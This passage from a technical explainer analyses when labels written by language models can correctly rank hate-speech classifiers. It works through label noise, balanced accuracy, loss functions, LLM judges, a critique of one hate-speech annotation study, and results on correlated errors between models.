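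This comparison is suggestive but not a proof, because it relies on a loose bound. The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the probability of an unlikely average falls as the sample grows. The proof holds only for large budgets, but single labels also consistently did best in exact calculations for nearly five billion combinations of settings with small samples. In another calculation from the same paper, which assumes independent errors, 1,500 single labels, each with a 75% chance of being correct, are enough to find the best of 17 classifiers with 95% probability if the best is 85% accurate and the others are at most 75% accurate.

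Dorner and Hardt still recommend several labels per item when a developer cares more about a classifier's exact accuracy than its rank, or when the items themselves are expensive to collect. They also suggest collecting several labels on a small sample at the start to find out where the instructions are unclear. Their theorem covers only two classes, and they leave the case of more than two as an open problem.

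The result was meant for crowd workers, but it suits model labels well. A language model that labels the same comment three times will often repeat its mistake, so a majority vote over its answers gains even less than one over three people's answers. At the prices that Hakimi and colleagues paid, one human label costs as much as about 77 model labels. If errors were independent and equally common in both classes, labeling 77 times as many comments would make up for any model error rate below about 44%, even if the human labels were perfect.

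That figure is unreliable because it assumes the errors are independent. Dorner and Hardt point out that if the worse classifier has enough extra shared errors to reverse the measured gap, the chance of picking the better classifier falls towards zero as more comments are labelled.

### Independent errors at different rates

Language models that write labels often do much worse on one class than on the other, as Imamovic and colleagues found with the models they tested. Unequal error rates can reverse the order of classifiers by accuracy even when the errors are independent.

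Suppose 30% of comments are hateful. The annotating model labels 55% of the hateful comments correctly (a sensitivity of 0.55) and 95% of the harmless ones (a specificity of 0.95), so its labels are 83% accurate overall (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.95). Classifier A flags a larger share of the hateful comments than classifier B, but also a larger share of the harmless ones, which means it has a higher false positive rate.

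| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy by human labels | 0.886 | 0.845 |
| Shared errors, as a share of all comments | 0.018 | 0.056 |
| Accuracy by model labels | 0.751 | 0.787 |
| Balanced accuracy by human labels | 0.890 | 0.775 |
| Balanced accuracy by model labels | 0.756 | 0.680 |

By human labels, A is 4.1 points more accurate. By model labels, B is 3.5 points more accurate.

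The order flips because B shares more errors with the annotating model than A does. B misses 40% of hateful comments and the annotating model misses 45%, so by chance alone both miss 18% of them, which is 5.4% of all comments. A misses only 10%, so A and the annotating model both miss 4.5% of hateful comments, or 1.35% of all comments. Harmless comments that a classifier and the annotating model both flag add a little to each figure. With these included, B has 3.8 points more shared errors than A, and twice that difference exceeds A's true lead.

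A's higher recall on hateful comments adds 9 points of accuracy (0.3 × 0.30), and its extra false alarms on harmless comments subtract 4.9 points (0.7 × 0.07). Scoring with the model labels multiplies each amount by 2a − 1, where a is the annotating model's accuracy on that class. This factor is 0.1 for hateful comments and 0.9 for harmless ones, so A's gain shrinks from 9 points to 0.9, while its loss shrinks only from 4.9 points to 4.4.

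With the same specificity, the annotating model would need a sensitivity above about 0.745 to keep A in front. Lowering specificity to 0.55, to match the current sensitivity, would also keep A in front, even though label accuracy would fall from 83% to 55%. Both factors would then be 0.1, and A would lead by 0.4 points on a large enough test set.

### Scores that keep the order

The last two rows of the table show that A stays ahead on balanced accuracy. This would be true with any independent errors that leave the labels better than chance. Measured recall is the share of flagged comments among those that the annotating model labels hateful. Some of these are really harmless. Call that share $\alpha$, and let $\beta$ be the share of hateful comments among those that the annotating model labels harmless. For a classifier with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, independent errors give

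$$\text{measured recall} = (1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha f$$

$$\text{measured false positive rate} = \beta r + (1-\beta)\,f$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $(1 - \alpha - \beta)(r - f)$. Balanced accuracy is $(1 + r - f)/2$, so label errors multiply every gap in balanced accuracy by the same factor, $1 - \alpha - \beta$. That factor is the annotating model's precision on positives plus its precision on negatives, minus 1. In the example, it is 0.825 + 0.831 − 1 = 0.656, so the gap between A and B shrinks from 11.5 points to 7.5.

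Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this for balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. They show that the same factor applies to AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For a classifier that outputs a number as well as a class, AUC is the probability that a random hateful comment gets a higher number than a random harmless one. They also prove that only the equal weighting of the two error rates used in balanced error preserves the order for every pattern of independent label errors. Accuracy weights the two rates by how common each class is, so it preserves the order only in special cases, such as when the labels' error rate is the same for both classes.

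The factor is positive whenever the annotating model is better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. But the factor can be very small when the class of interest is rare. If 2% of comments are hateful, an annotating model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has a precision of 25% on positives, because harmless comments are so common that they make up most of what it flags. The factor is then 0.24, and a 10-point gap in balanced accuracy shrinks to 2.4 points. The order is still preserved in theory, but detecting it takes a large test set.

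F1 has no such guarantee. Model labels keep A ahead of B in the worked example, but they can reverse the order of other classifiers. A third classifier, C, has a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.01. A ranks above C by human labels, with an F1 of 0.826 against 0.812, but below it by model labels, with 0.551 against 0.556. F1 can still preserve the order in special cases, such as when classifiers differ only in how many of their predictions have been randomly flipped and the labels meet a further condition.

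Switching to balanced accuracy preserves only the order by balanced accuracy. A platform may instead want the classifier with the best F1, which may be a different one. Menon and colleagues show that the two equations above can be solved for the true recall and false positive rate, from which any of these scores follows. Solving them requires knowing $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and estimating those takes some human labels unless another assumption determines them.

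Developers whose classifiers output numbers can also set each classifier's threshold so that all of them flag the same number of comments. If the errors are independent, the number of flagged comments that the annotating model also labels hateful then rises linearly with the number that really are hateful. So the classifier that flags the largest number of truly hateful comments ranks first by accuracy, precision, recall and F1 under both sets of labels. The flip above was possible because A flags 35% of comments and B flags 21.5%. However, this method compares the classifiers only at the chosen thresholds, and a developer may plan to use them at others.

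### Losses that keep the order

Researchers can also rank classifiers by a loss, which penalises each prediction by how far the classifier's number was from the label. Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, calls a loss order-preserving if label errors multiply every gap by the same positive factor. The factor is $2\gamma - 1$, where $\gamma$ is the share of correct labels, which equals the $1 - 2e$ of the equal-rate case. A loss has this property if the penalties a prediction would get under the two labels always add up to the same total. Ordinary error counting qualifies because every prediction is wrong under exactly one of the two labels, so the total is always 1.

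Log loss, a common score for predicted probabilities, does not always preserve the order of classifiers when labels contain errors. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the label. Suppose one classifier is always right with 99.9% confidence, and another is always right with 80% confidence. With perfect labels, their log losses are 0.001 and 0.22, so the more confident classifier ranks first. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the losses are 1.38 and 0.50, and the order reverses because the more confident classifier's penalty is 6.9 on each wrong label. Haddad uses a similar example, a perfect classifier with increasingly large scores, to prove that log loss and several related losses do not preserve the order.

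van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, had already proved a stronger result for equal error rates. They show that the constant total is necessary as well as sufficient, if a loss is to keep every possible pair of classifiers in order. Their work also corrects one of Haddad's examples. Haddad lists hinge loss, which is common in training, as having a constant total, but this is true only for scores between −1 and 1.

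Haddad's derivations assume the same error rate in both classes, but Haddad says in a footnote that the results hold almost unchanged otherwise. This is true for AUC, as Menon and colleagues proved, and for DCG (discounted cumulative gain), a search measure that adds up the relevant results at the top of a list, giving more weight to higher places. It is false for accuracy, as the flip between A and B shows. DCG is different because every search system fills the same number of top places, much like classifiers that all flag the same number of comments, so irrelevant results wrongly labelled as relevant add the same expected amount to every system's score. This may be part of why rankings of search systems tolerate poor labels so well, but it does not apply to classifiers that flag different numbers of comments. Even for DCG, Haddad's guarantee requires the error rates to be the same for every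 query.

### Two score levels and three

Accuracy scores each prediction as right or wrong. Judges of chatbots often use more levels, such as wrong, partly right and right. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when a judge's scores can reveal the true ranking without any human scores, given an unlimited number of questions.

With two levels, the true ranking can provably be recovered if the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system it scores. The ranking can still be recovered if a judge treats its own answers differently, as long as there are at least two judges and four systems.

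For classifiers, the requirement of equal error rates takes more than constant sensitivity and specificity in the annotating model. A model label in effect marks each prediction right or wrong, so the labels must mark as right the same share of every classifier's mistakes, and the same share of every classifier's correct predictions. In the worked example, sensitivity and specificity never change, but the labels mark 16% of A's mistakes as right and 36% of B's, because B makes more of its mistakes on hateful comments, where the labels are worse.

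We can picture the proof for two levels as a line showing how often a judge marks a system's answers as right. A system whose answers were all truly wrong would be at one point, perhaps 20% if the judge is lenient, and a system whose answers were all truly right would be at another, perhaps 85%. Every real system falls between these two points, and the closer it is to the second, the better it is. We can therefore rank the systems without knowing where the end points are, as long as we know which end is the good one.

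With three levels, the judge's scores for a system can be plotted as a point in a triangle instead of on a line. The corners of a smaller triangle inside it are the points for systems whose answers all deserve 1, all deserve 2 or all deserve 3. The farther a system's point is from the side joining the corners for 2 and 3, the larger the share of its answers that deserve a 1. But the scores don't determine where the corners are, because several different triangles can fit around the same points. Tilting that side can change which of two points is farther from it. Vossler and colleagues prove that the true order therefore can't be recovered for some sets of systems, even if the judge has the same error rates for every system.

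An invented example with two chatbots and 100 answers each shows how this happens.

| | Answers at level 1 | Answers at level 2 | Answers at level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores for X | 40 | 10 | 50 | 2.10 |
| Judge's scores for Y | 35 | 35 | 30 | 1.95 |
| True scores for X, if the judge is harsh | 30 | 20 | 50 | 2.20 |
| True scores for Y, if the judge is harsh | 0 | 70 | 30 | 2.30 |

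If the judge makes no mistakes, X is better. But the judge may be harsh and give a 1 to half of the answers that deserve a 2. Then X's 10 twos mean that 20 of its answers deserved a 2, and Y's 35 mean that 70 did, so Y is better. Both explanations fit the judge's scores perfectly, and in both the judge applies the same standard to X and Y. Having the judge score more answers would not help decide between them, but a few human scores for answers that the judge gave a 1 would.

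A classifier scored only as right or wrong has two score levels, however many classes it can choose from. A test that gives partial credit adds a third level, for instance by counting "mildly toxic" as half right for a comment labelled "severely toxic".

The theorem proves only that some rankings cannot be recovered. Vossler and colleagues tested how much this matters on five chatbot benchmarks. They estimated the ranking from the judges' scores, then let the judges' error rates vary more and more between systems and checked how far the ranking moved. On three benchmarks it hardly moved, with correlations above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.86 on a set of mathematics problems with three score levels, and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions scored right or wrong. One of the three stable benchmarks used only two score levels, so having only two levels matters less in practice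 than whether the systems are far apart and the judge treats them alike.

The same experiments show that intervals computed from a judge's scores alone can be unreliable. On MMLU-Pro, 95% bootstrap intervals contained a system's true rank only 47% of the time, because resampling the questions accounts for chance but not for the judge's errors. Intervals from the paper's own method, which allows for uncertainty about those errors, contained the true rank every time but were much wider. The judges there were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, chosen because they were imperfect. A stronger judge would make fewer errors, but resampling would still not account for the ones it made.

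## What did the hate speech experiment show?

The most direct evidence that model labels can rank classifiers comes from a hate speech study that Piot and colleagues released in December 2025 and presented in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources. They had three small language models label posts that people had already labelled, and two of the three did barely better than guessing. They then used the models' labels to rank a set of artificial classifiers, and most of the resulting orders were close to the order given by the human labels. The ranking result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the way they built the classifiers makes a similar order likely even when the labels are poor.

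### The posts and the prompt

The researchers wanted to compare three models with three people, so they kept only posts that exactly three people had labelled.

| Data set | Language | Posts | Posts on which all three people agreed | Hateful by human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETESTS | Spanish | 9,906 | 87% | 26.3% |
| HateXplain | English | 20,109 | 69% | 29.5% |
| Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) | English | 9,133 | 70% | 25.6% |

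The selection probably made MHS easier. The full collection has 39,565 posts, and Piot and colleagues dropped every post that any annotator had marked "unclear". Models and classifiers are most likely to mislabel those posts.

Some of the human annotators also answered a different question from the one given to the models. HateXplain's annotators could choose "normal", "offensive" or "hate speech", and the researchers counted "offensive" as not hateful. DETESTS is about racial stereotypes, not hate speech. *DETEction and classification of racial STereotypes in Spanish*, by its organisers Taulé, Frenda and colleagues, lists 5,629 texts from an earlier corpus also called DETESTS and 4,277 from a collection of tweets about racial hoaxes. *Bridging Gaps in Hate Speech Detection* (Piot, Pichel Campos and Parapar, 2025) quotes the definition of a stereotype used for the labels, which covers any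 belief that extends one characteristic to a whole outgroup. A comment that immigrants are all hard workers would fit that definition without being hateful. According to *DETESTS Dis*, a description of the data for competitors, the annotators were a researcher and two linguistics students trained for the task. Their training may be why they agreed so much more often than the annotators of the English posts.

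The annotating models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo, and a DeepSeek model made by training Llama 3.1 8B on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. All three date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far weaker than the best models now available. They ran in 4-bit form, which saves memory by storing each parameter less precisely.

Each model got the same short prompt, which told it to act as a content moderation system and to answer True if a message contained hate speech and False if it did not. The prompt gave no examples and no definition of hate speech, so the models did not see the one the researchers used. Under that definition, hate speech must promote violence, discrimination or hostility towards people because of attributes such as race, religion or gender, so merely offensive posts do not count. The software also blocked every output except the words True and False. This restriction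 may have hurt the DeepSeek model most, since it was trained to reason in writing before answering.

### How well the labels matched

The table gives each model's kappa with the human label. The last row is the average kappa between one person and the other two.

| | DETESTS | HateXplain | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 0.309 | 0.343 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek | 0.042 | 0.005 | −0.017 |
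| One person | 0.838 | 0.468 | 0.481 |

It is harder to agree with two people than with a majority of three. Nemo's kappa with the same pairs of people was about 0.30 on DETESTS, 0.24 on HateXplain and 0.22 on MHS. On the English posts, Nemo, the best of the models, agreed with people about half as well, beyond chance, as another person did. The other two models were close to chance on every dataset.

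Piot and colleagues suspected that kappa was too harsh for a subjective task, so they also used a method called cross-replication reliability, or xRR (their first version calls it "cross-Rater Reliability"). Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, designed it to compare two groups of annotators who label the same items. It starts with a cross-kappa, which pairs every label from one group with every label from the other:

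$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

Here $d_o$ is the share of cross-group pairs that disagree on the same item, and $d_e$ is the share that would disagree if the two labels came from items picked at random. People who disagree among themselves can't agree consistently with anyone else, so the method then divides by the geometric mean of the two groups' internal kappas:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_{\text{group 1}} \times \kappa_{\text{group 2}}}}$$

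Wong and colleagues illustrate this with people in Mexico City and Budapest who labelled the emotions on faces in videos. For "awe", the cross-kappa between the cities was 0.08, but the internal kappa was 0.12 in each city, so the normalised value was 0.69. The two groups saw awe in roughly the same faces, although labellers within each city agreed very little.

The normalised value for the three language models and the three people was 0.36 on DETESTS and 0.41 on each of the English sets. Piot and colleagues read this as a "fair to moderate" similarity that ordinary kappa had not shown, but they still concluded that the models were not reliable annotators.

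Even that modest improvement is doubtful. The published figures imply cross-kappas of about 0.14, 0.15 and 0.12. Normalising roughly triples them, largely because the models agreed little with one another (their average internal kappa was between 0.17 and 0.24). Wong and colleagues advise checking first that the two groups have similar internal agreement, which was not the case here. On DETESTS, the people's internal kappa was 0.78 and the models' was 0.20. The method also treats the members of a group as interchangeable, which is reasonable for crowd workers but not for these three models, because one is clearly better than the others. For comparisons with experts, Wong and colleagues suggest dividing by the experts' internal kappa alone. Treating the human annotators as the experts would give normalised values of about 0.18, 0.28 and 0.24.

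How much the models agree with one another also depends heavily on the measure used. Cohen's kappa allows each annotator a different rate of flagging posts, while Fleiss' kappa assumes one rate for all. By Fleiss' kappa, the models' agreement was 0.05 on DETESTS and slightly below zero on both English sets, where the normalised value would be undefined. The large gap between the two measures suggests that the models flagged very different shares of the posts, which matters for the ranking test.

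### Ranking artificial classifiers

No trained classifier took part in the ranking test. Piot and colleagues made artificial ones from the human labels, in these steps:

1. Start with an imaginary classifier whose predictions are the human labels themselves, so that its F1 is 1.
2. Pick a percentage p and flip that share of the predictions at random, from hateful to not hateful or the reverse.
3. Compute the F1 of the flipped predictions against the human labels, and again against the model labels.
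4. Repeat this for other values of p, rank the resulting classifiers by each of the two F1 scores, and compute Kendall's tau between the rankings.

MHS has about 2,342 hateful posts and 6,791 harmless ones. A classifier with 10% of its predictions flipped misses about 234 hateful posts and wrongly flags about 679 harmless ones, which gives it an F1 of 0.82. Flipping 30% lowers F1 to 0.54 or 0.55. The ranking from human labels therefore almost exactly follows p, the share of predictions flipped, from lowest to highest.

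The paper doesn't list the values of p, but there were probably many, because it reports some taus as high as 0.999. With 20 classifiers, a single reversed pair would lower tau to 0.99.

| Labels used for scoring | Tau, DETESTS | Tau, HateXplain | Tau, MHS | F1 difference, DETESTS | F1 difference, HateXplain | F1 difference, MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.041 | −0.074 | −0.006 |
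| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.931 | 0.846 | 0.788 | 0.357 | 0.338 | 0.351 |
| DeepSeek | 0.893 | 0.419 | −0.747 | 0.342 | 0.370 | 0.351 |
| Majority of the three models | 0.910 | 0.825 | 0.743 | 0.353 | 0.348 | 0.347 |

Nemo's labels put about 97% of pairs in the human order on all three data sets. Llama's labels also did well, with 89% of pairs in the human order on MHS despite a kappa of 0.023. DeepSeek's results ranged from good on DETESTS to nearly backwards on MHS, where only 13% of pairs were in the human order.

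Combining the models by majority vote gave a lower tau than using Nemo or Llama alone on every data set. Two near-chance models can outvote a better one, and these two started from the same Llama model, so they may well make the same mistakes. Adding annotating models is only useful if they are all reasonably good and make mistakes on different posts.

Piot and colleagues also ranked the classifiers by each person's labels, and got taus of 0.995 or higher. It would be unfair to hold the language models to this standard, because each person's vote counted towards the majority from which the classifiers were made, so each person was partly compared with themselves.

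The F1 differences need care as well. The paper describes them as mean absolute differences, but its formula averages the human-label F1 minus the model-label F1 with the sign kept, so scores that are too low and scores that are too high cancel out. Nemo's tiny average on MHS has to come from such cancelling. By human labels the unflipped classifier has an F1 of 1. By Nemo's labels, its F1 is simply Nemo's own F1 against people. If $\pi$ is the share of posts that are hateful by the human label and $\lambda$ the share that the model flags, that F1 is

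$$F1 = \kappa + (1-\kappa)\,\frac{2\pi\lambda}{\pi+\lambda}$$

With a kappa of 0.296 and 25.6% hateful posts, the best classifier's F1 against Nemo's labels cannot exceed 0.58, whatever share of posts Nemo flagged. That is at least 42 points too low, so the average error of −0.006 is possible only if other classifiers scored too high. The paper's conclusion that the stronger model caused "minimal" distortion in F1 is therefore wrong for individual scores.

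Piot and colleagues conclude that language models "can reliably reproduce" the relative performance of classifiers, and that preserving the classifiers' order is a weaker requirement than matching human labels item by item. They say the result depends on the model and the data set, and that carefully chosen model labels can support comparisons when human labels are scarce, provided that someone verifies the correlation on the target data set. They also note that they tested only two classes, two languages and one simple prompt.

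### Why random flips make the test easy

Random flips do not depend on what a post says. A flipped classifier is as likely to fail on an obvious slur as on an ambiguous joke, so its errors are independent of the annotating model's. This is the easiest case for model labels. Real classifiers may fail on the same posts as the annotating model, and the experiment did not test that case.

We can calculate exactly how good the labels must be to pass. The analysis below is ours, not Piot and colleagues'.

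Let $P$ be the annotating model's precision by the human labels. The posts it flags correctly make up a share $\lambda P$ of the total, and those it flags wrongly a share $\lambda(1-P)$. A classifier with a share $p$ of its predictions flipped flags $1-p$ of the first group and $p$ of the second. Classifier and annotating model therefore both flag

$$\lambda P(1-p) + \lambda(1-P)p = \lambda\,[P + p(1-2P)]$$

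The classifier's flags in total cover $\pi(1-p) + (1-\pi)p$, or $\pi + p(1-2\pi)$. F1 is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two flagged shares:

$$F1(p) = \frac{2\lambda\,[P + p(1-2P)]}{\pi + \lambda + p(1-2\pi)}$$

The top and bottom are both straight lines in $p$, and a ratio of two straight lines either falls over the whole range, rises over the whole range or stays flat. The order survives if it falls, since more flips should mean a lower score. It falls when $(1-2P)(\pi+\lambda)$ is less than $P(1-2\pi)$, which rearranges to

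$$P > \frac{\pi + \lambda}{1 + 2\lambda}$$

If fewer than half of the posts are hateful, the right-hand side is always below one half. Any annotating model that is right about most of the posts it flags will therefore pass, even if it misses nearly all the hateful ones, and so will many worse models.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 250 are hateful, and two annotating models each flag 100 posts. One model is careless, and 40 of the posts it flags are hateful. The other flags posts at random, so about 25 of its 100 are hateful. The formula requires a precision above 0.35 / 1.2, or 29%, which only the careless model meets.

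| Predictions flipped | F1 by human labels | F1 by the careless model's labels | F1 by the guessing model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.229 | 0.143 |
| 10% | 0.818 | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| 20% | 0.667 | 0.196 | 0.156 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.184 | 0.160 |
| 40% | 0.429 | 0.175 | 0.164 |

The careless model finds only 16% of the hateful posts, most of the posts it flags are not hateful, and its kappa with the human labels is 0.10. Its labels still rank all the classifiers in the right order, while the guessing model's labels completely reverse that order.

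These figures are averages over many random flips. On a large enough test set, tau in this experiment would be either 1 or −1 unless the precision fell exactly on the threshold. A tau such as DeepSeek's 0.419 on HateXplain therefore probably means that the slope was so shallow that chance differences between the flips reordered neighbouring classifiers. It doesn't mean that the labels were right about some kinds of classifier and wrong about others.

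Ranking by accuracy would have been an even easier test, because the order stays correct whenever the model labels match the human labels on more than half of the posts. A program that answered False to every post would match the human labels on 74% of MHS. Its labels would rank all the artificial classifiers correctly, because classifiers with more flips flag more posts, and every flagged post would count as a mistake.

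### When the order reverses

The guessing model's labels reverse the order because most posts are harmless. Random flips therefore add more flags than they remove, so the most heavily flipped classifiers flag the most posts. Against labels that carry no information, a classifier that flags more posts has higher recall and the same precision, so its F1 is higher. For a guessing model, $P$ equals $\pi$ in the formula, and the condition reduces to $\pi > 1/2$, whatever share of posts the model flags.

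DeepSeek's result on MHS fits this. Its kappa was −0.017, so its labels were slightly worse than random guesses, and only 25.6% of the posts were hateful. For these values the formula predicts a reversed ranking, and the reported tau was −0.747. If 60% of the posts had been hateful, random labels would have passed the test. F1's sensitivity to the mix of classes causes problems even when the labels are perfect. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that two classifiers can swap ranks by F1 when only the share of positives in the test set changes.

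Llama's success on MHS looks odder, because its kappa was only 0.04 higher than DeepSeek's. Rewriting the precision condition in terms of kappa helps to explain it:

$$\kappa > \frac{2\lambda^2(1-2\pi)}{(1+2\lambda)(\pi+\lambda-2\pi\lambda)}$$

The bar is extremely low for a model that flags few posts and rises quickly as the model flags more. On MHS, the bar would be as follows.

| Share of posts the model flags | Kappa needed to keep the order |
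|---|---|
| 5% | 0.008 |
| 25% | 0.107 |
| 50% | 0.244 |

Llama's kappa of 0.023 is high enough if Llama flagged less than about 9% of the posts, and Nemo's kappa of 0.296 is high enough unless Nemo flagged more than about 60%. The paper doesn't report the share flagged for MHS, but the large gap between the two kinds of kappa would make sense if Llama and DeepSeek flagged few posts and Nemo flagged many.

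A low flagging rate would also explain why Llama's tau was 0.79 and not closer to 1. If Llama flagged 3% of the posts in MHS, its kappa would imply an F1 of about 0.08 for the perfect classifier and 0.06 for one that has half its predictions flipped, which is no better than chance. The scores of all the classifiers in between would have to fit within that range of 0.02. Random variation in which predictions are flipped moves each score by 0.003 or 0.004, easily enough to swap neighbours in the ranking. So Llama's labels could pass this test while being almost useless for telling apart two real classifiers of similar quality, even if their errors were independent of Llama's.

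As with the search systems, a low kappa did not by itself mean a wrong ranking. But the experiment also showed that labels close to chance can reverse a ranking, so the choice of annotating model matters. Nemo's taus of about 0.95 add little support for using its labels on real classifiers, because far worse labels would also have produced high taus.

This affects how to run the check that Piot and colleagues ask for. If someone tested the correlation on a new data set by flipping human labels at random, they would again get a high tau from almost any labels that were somewhat better than guesses. A useful check needs the predictions of trained classifiers on posts that people have labelled, so that any mistakes the classifiers share with the annotating model can affect the result.

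## Why can accurate labels still reverse the order?

Labels that are right most of the time can still rank the worse of two classifiers first when classifiers fail on the same texts as the annotating model.

Suppose an annotating model mislabels 200 of 1,000 comments. Classifier A gets 100 comments wrong, including 80 of those 200. Classifier B gets 120 wrong, including 100 of the same 200.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
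|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on the 800 comments with right labels | 780 | 780 |
| Correct predictions on the 200 comments with wrong labels | 120 | 100 |
| Accuracy by human labels | 90% | 88% |
| Predictions that match the model labels | 780 + 80 | 780 + 100 |
| Accuracy by model labels | 86% | 88% |

The two classifiers are equally accurate on the correctly labelled comments. A's whole lead comes from comments that the annotating model mislabels, where every correct prediction counts as a mistake. With two classes, a classifier's true lead is its lead on the correctly labelled comments plus its lead on the mislabelled ones, while its measured lead is the first minus the second. The order therefore reverses when a classifier is better mainly because it avoids the annotating model's mistakes.

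The labels in this example are 80% accurate. If their errors had been independent of the models' errors and equally common in both classes, A would have shared about 20 errors with the labels and B about 24, and A would still have led by 1.2 points.

### Classifiers that are better than the annotating model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the whole order can turn around. Their Proposition 1 is about two-class problems in which every classifier is right wherever the annotating model is right. All of a classifier's errors are then shared errors, so $s = e_c$, and the formula for measured accuracy becomes

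$$1 - e_c - e_m + 2e_c = 1 - e_m + e_c$$

Fixing a mistake lowers a classifier's score, because the wrong prediction matched a wrong label. A classifier with more mistakes therefore gets a higher score, and the measured order is the exact reverse of the true one.

In the opposite case, the annotating model is right wherever a classifier is right. Then $s = e_m$ and measured accuracy is $1 - e_c + e_m$, so every score is too high by the same amount and the order is correct. The table shows both cases for an annotating model that is 80% accurate and classifiers with nested mistakes, meaning that each classifier is right wherever a weaker one is right.

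| Accuracy by human labels | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by model labels | 90% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% |

The best classifier gets the lowest score, and the one that copies the annotating model exactly gets the highest. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ian Soboroff's warning that letting a language model write the answer key means "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance".

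Real mistakes don't nest this neatly, but Dorner and colleagues cite Mania and Sra's observation that when one classifier beats another on real data, it is mostly right wherever the weaker one is right. An annotating model is therefore much safer for ranking classifiers weaker than itself. For hate speech, it can't be assumed that the annotating model is better than the classifiers it ranks. In a study by Hakimi and colleagues, crowd workers rejected many of the comments that GPT-5.2 flagged, and a classifier trained on human labels for the same definition might do better.

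Dorner and colleagues tested the idea on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four possible answers each. A language model that answers such questions is acting as a classifier. In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote the answer key and got 84% of the answers right. The classifiers were Claude Sonnet and fictitious models made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers until accuracy had risen by a chosen amount. GPT-4's key badly distorted their order. Each correction lowered the score by that key if GPT-4 had made the same mistake, raised it if GPT-4 was right, and left it unchanged if GPT-4 had picked a different wrong answer.

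The second test used real classifiers, the ten models that led Stanford's HELM leaderboard on MMLU in July 2024. Llama 3 70B wrote the answer key and got 79% of the answers right. Its key changed the order a great deal but did not fully reverse it. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer annotating models make fewer mistakes, but so do newer classifiers, and the problem depends on whether the annotator is better than the classifiers.

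A third test shows that the accuracy of the labels explains little about the ranking. Dorner and colleagues made an artificial answer key that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise gave a random wrong answer. Scoring the models against this key still ranked them almost perfectly.

### What a high agreement rate guarantees

Researchers often justify model labels by reporting how often they agree with human ones. Proposition 2 gives the strongest guarantee that this agreement rate can provide. Let $r$ be the share of items on which the two sets of labels agree about whether a classifier's prediction is right. With two classes, $r is the accuracy of the model labels. A classifier's measured accuracy can be wrong by up to $1 - r$ in either direction. Because one classifier's score could be too low by this amount and another's too high, two classifiers are guaranteed to be ranked correctly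 only if their accuracies differ by more than $2(1 - r)$. That is 20 percentage points when $r$ is 0.90 and 2 points when it is 0.99.

This matches the earlier condition that the label error rate must be less than half the true gap. Proposition 2 shows that errors as large as $1 - r$ are possible, so agreement alone can't guarantee a smaller error. Suppose the labels are wrong on 100 of 1,000 comments. Classifier A is 85% accurate and is right on all 100, while classifier B is 70% accurate and is wrong on all 100. Scored against these labels, A is 75% accurate and B is 80% accurate, so labels that are 90% accurate can reverse the order of two classifiers whose true accuracies differ by 15 points.

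Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, ranking leading models correctly would need an agreement rate above 99% for every model in the ranking. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because it assumes that two classifiers behave in opposite ways on every mislabelled item. The actual risk of a wrong ranking depends on which mistakes classifiers and annotating models share.

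### Mistakes that language models have in common

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

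When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or were built on the same base model. More accurate models also agreed more often on questions they both got wrong, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

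These percentages matter for tasks with many classes. With two classes, two wrong answers always match, so the relevant measure is how often both models get the same example wrong.

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared mistakes affect scores by using the answers of each company's most accurate model as the key for all the other models. Every key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the model that supplied it, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. The formula for measured accuracy explains why. With two classes, measured accuracy minus true accuracy is $2s - e_m$, so a classifier's score is too high exactly when it shares more than half of the annotating model's errors. Weak classifiers make more mistakes, so they tend to share more of those errors.

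Scores that are wrong in this way can still be in the right order. The extra credit for classifiers related to the annotating model is a greater risk to the ranking, because it can place one of them above an unrelated classifier of about the same quality. Kim and colleagues advise measuring the error against true labels for each pairing of annotating model and classifier. A single accuracy figure for the annotating model would miss the differences between pairings.

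### Classifiers built from the annotating model

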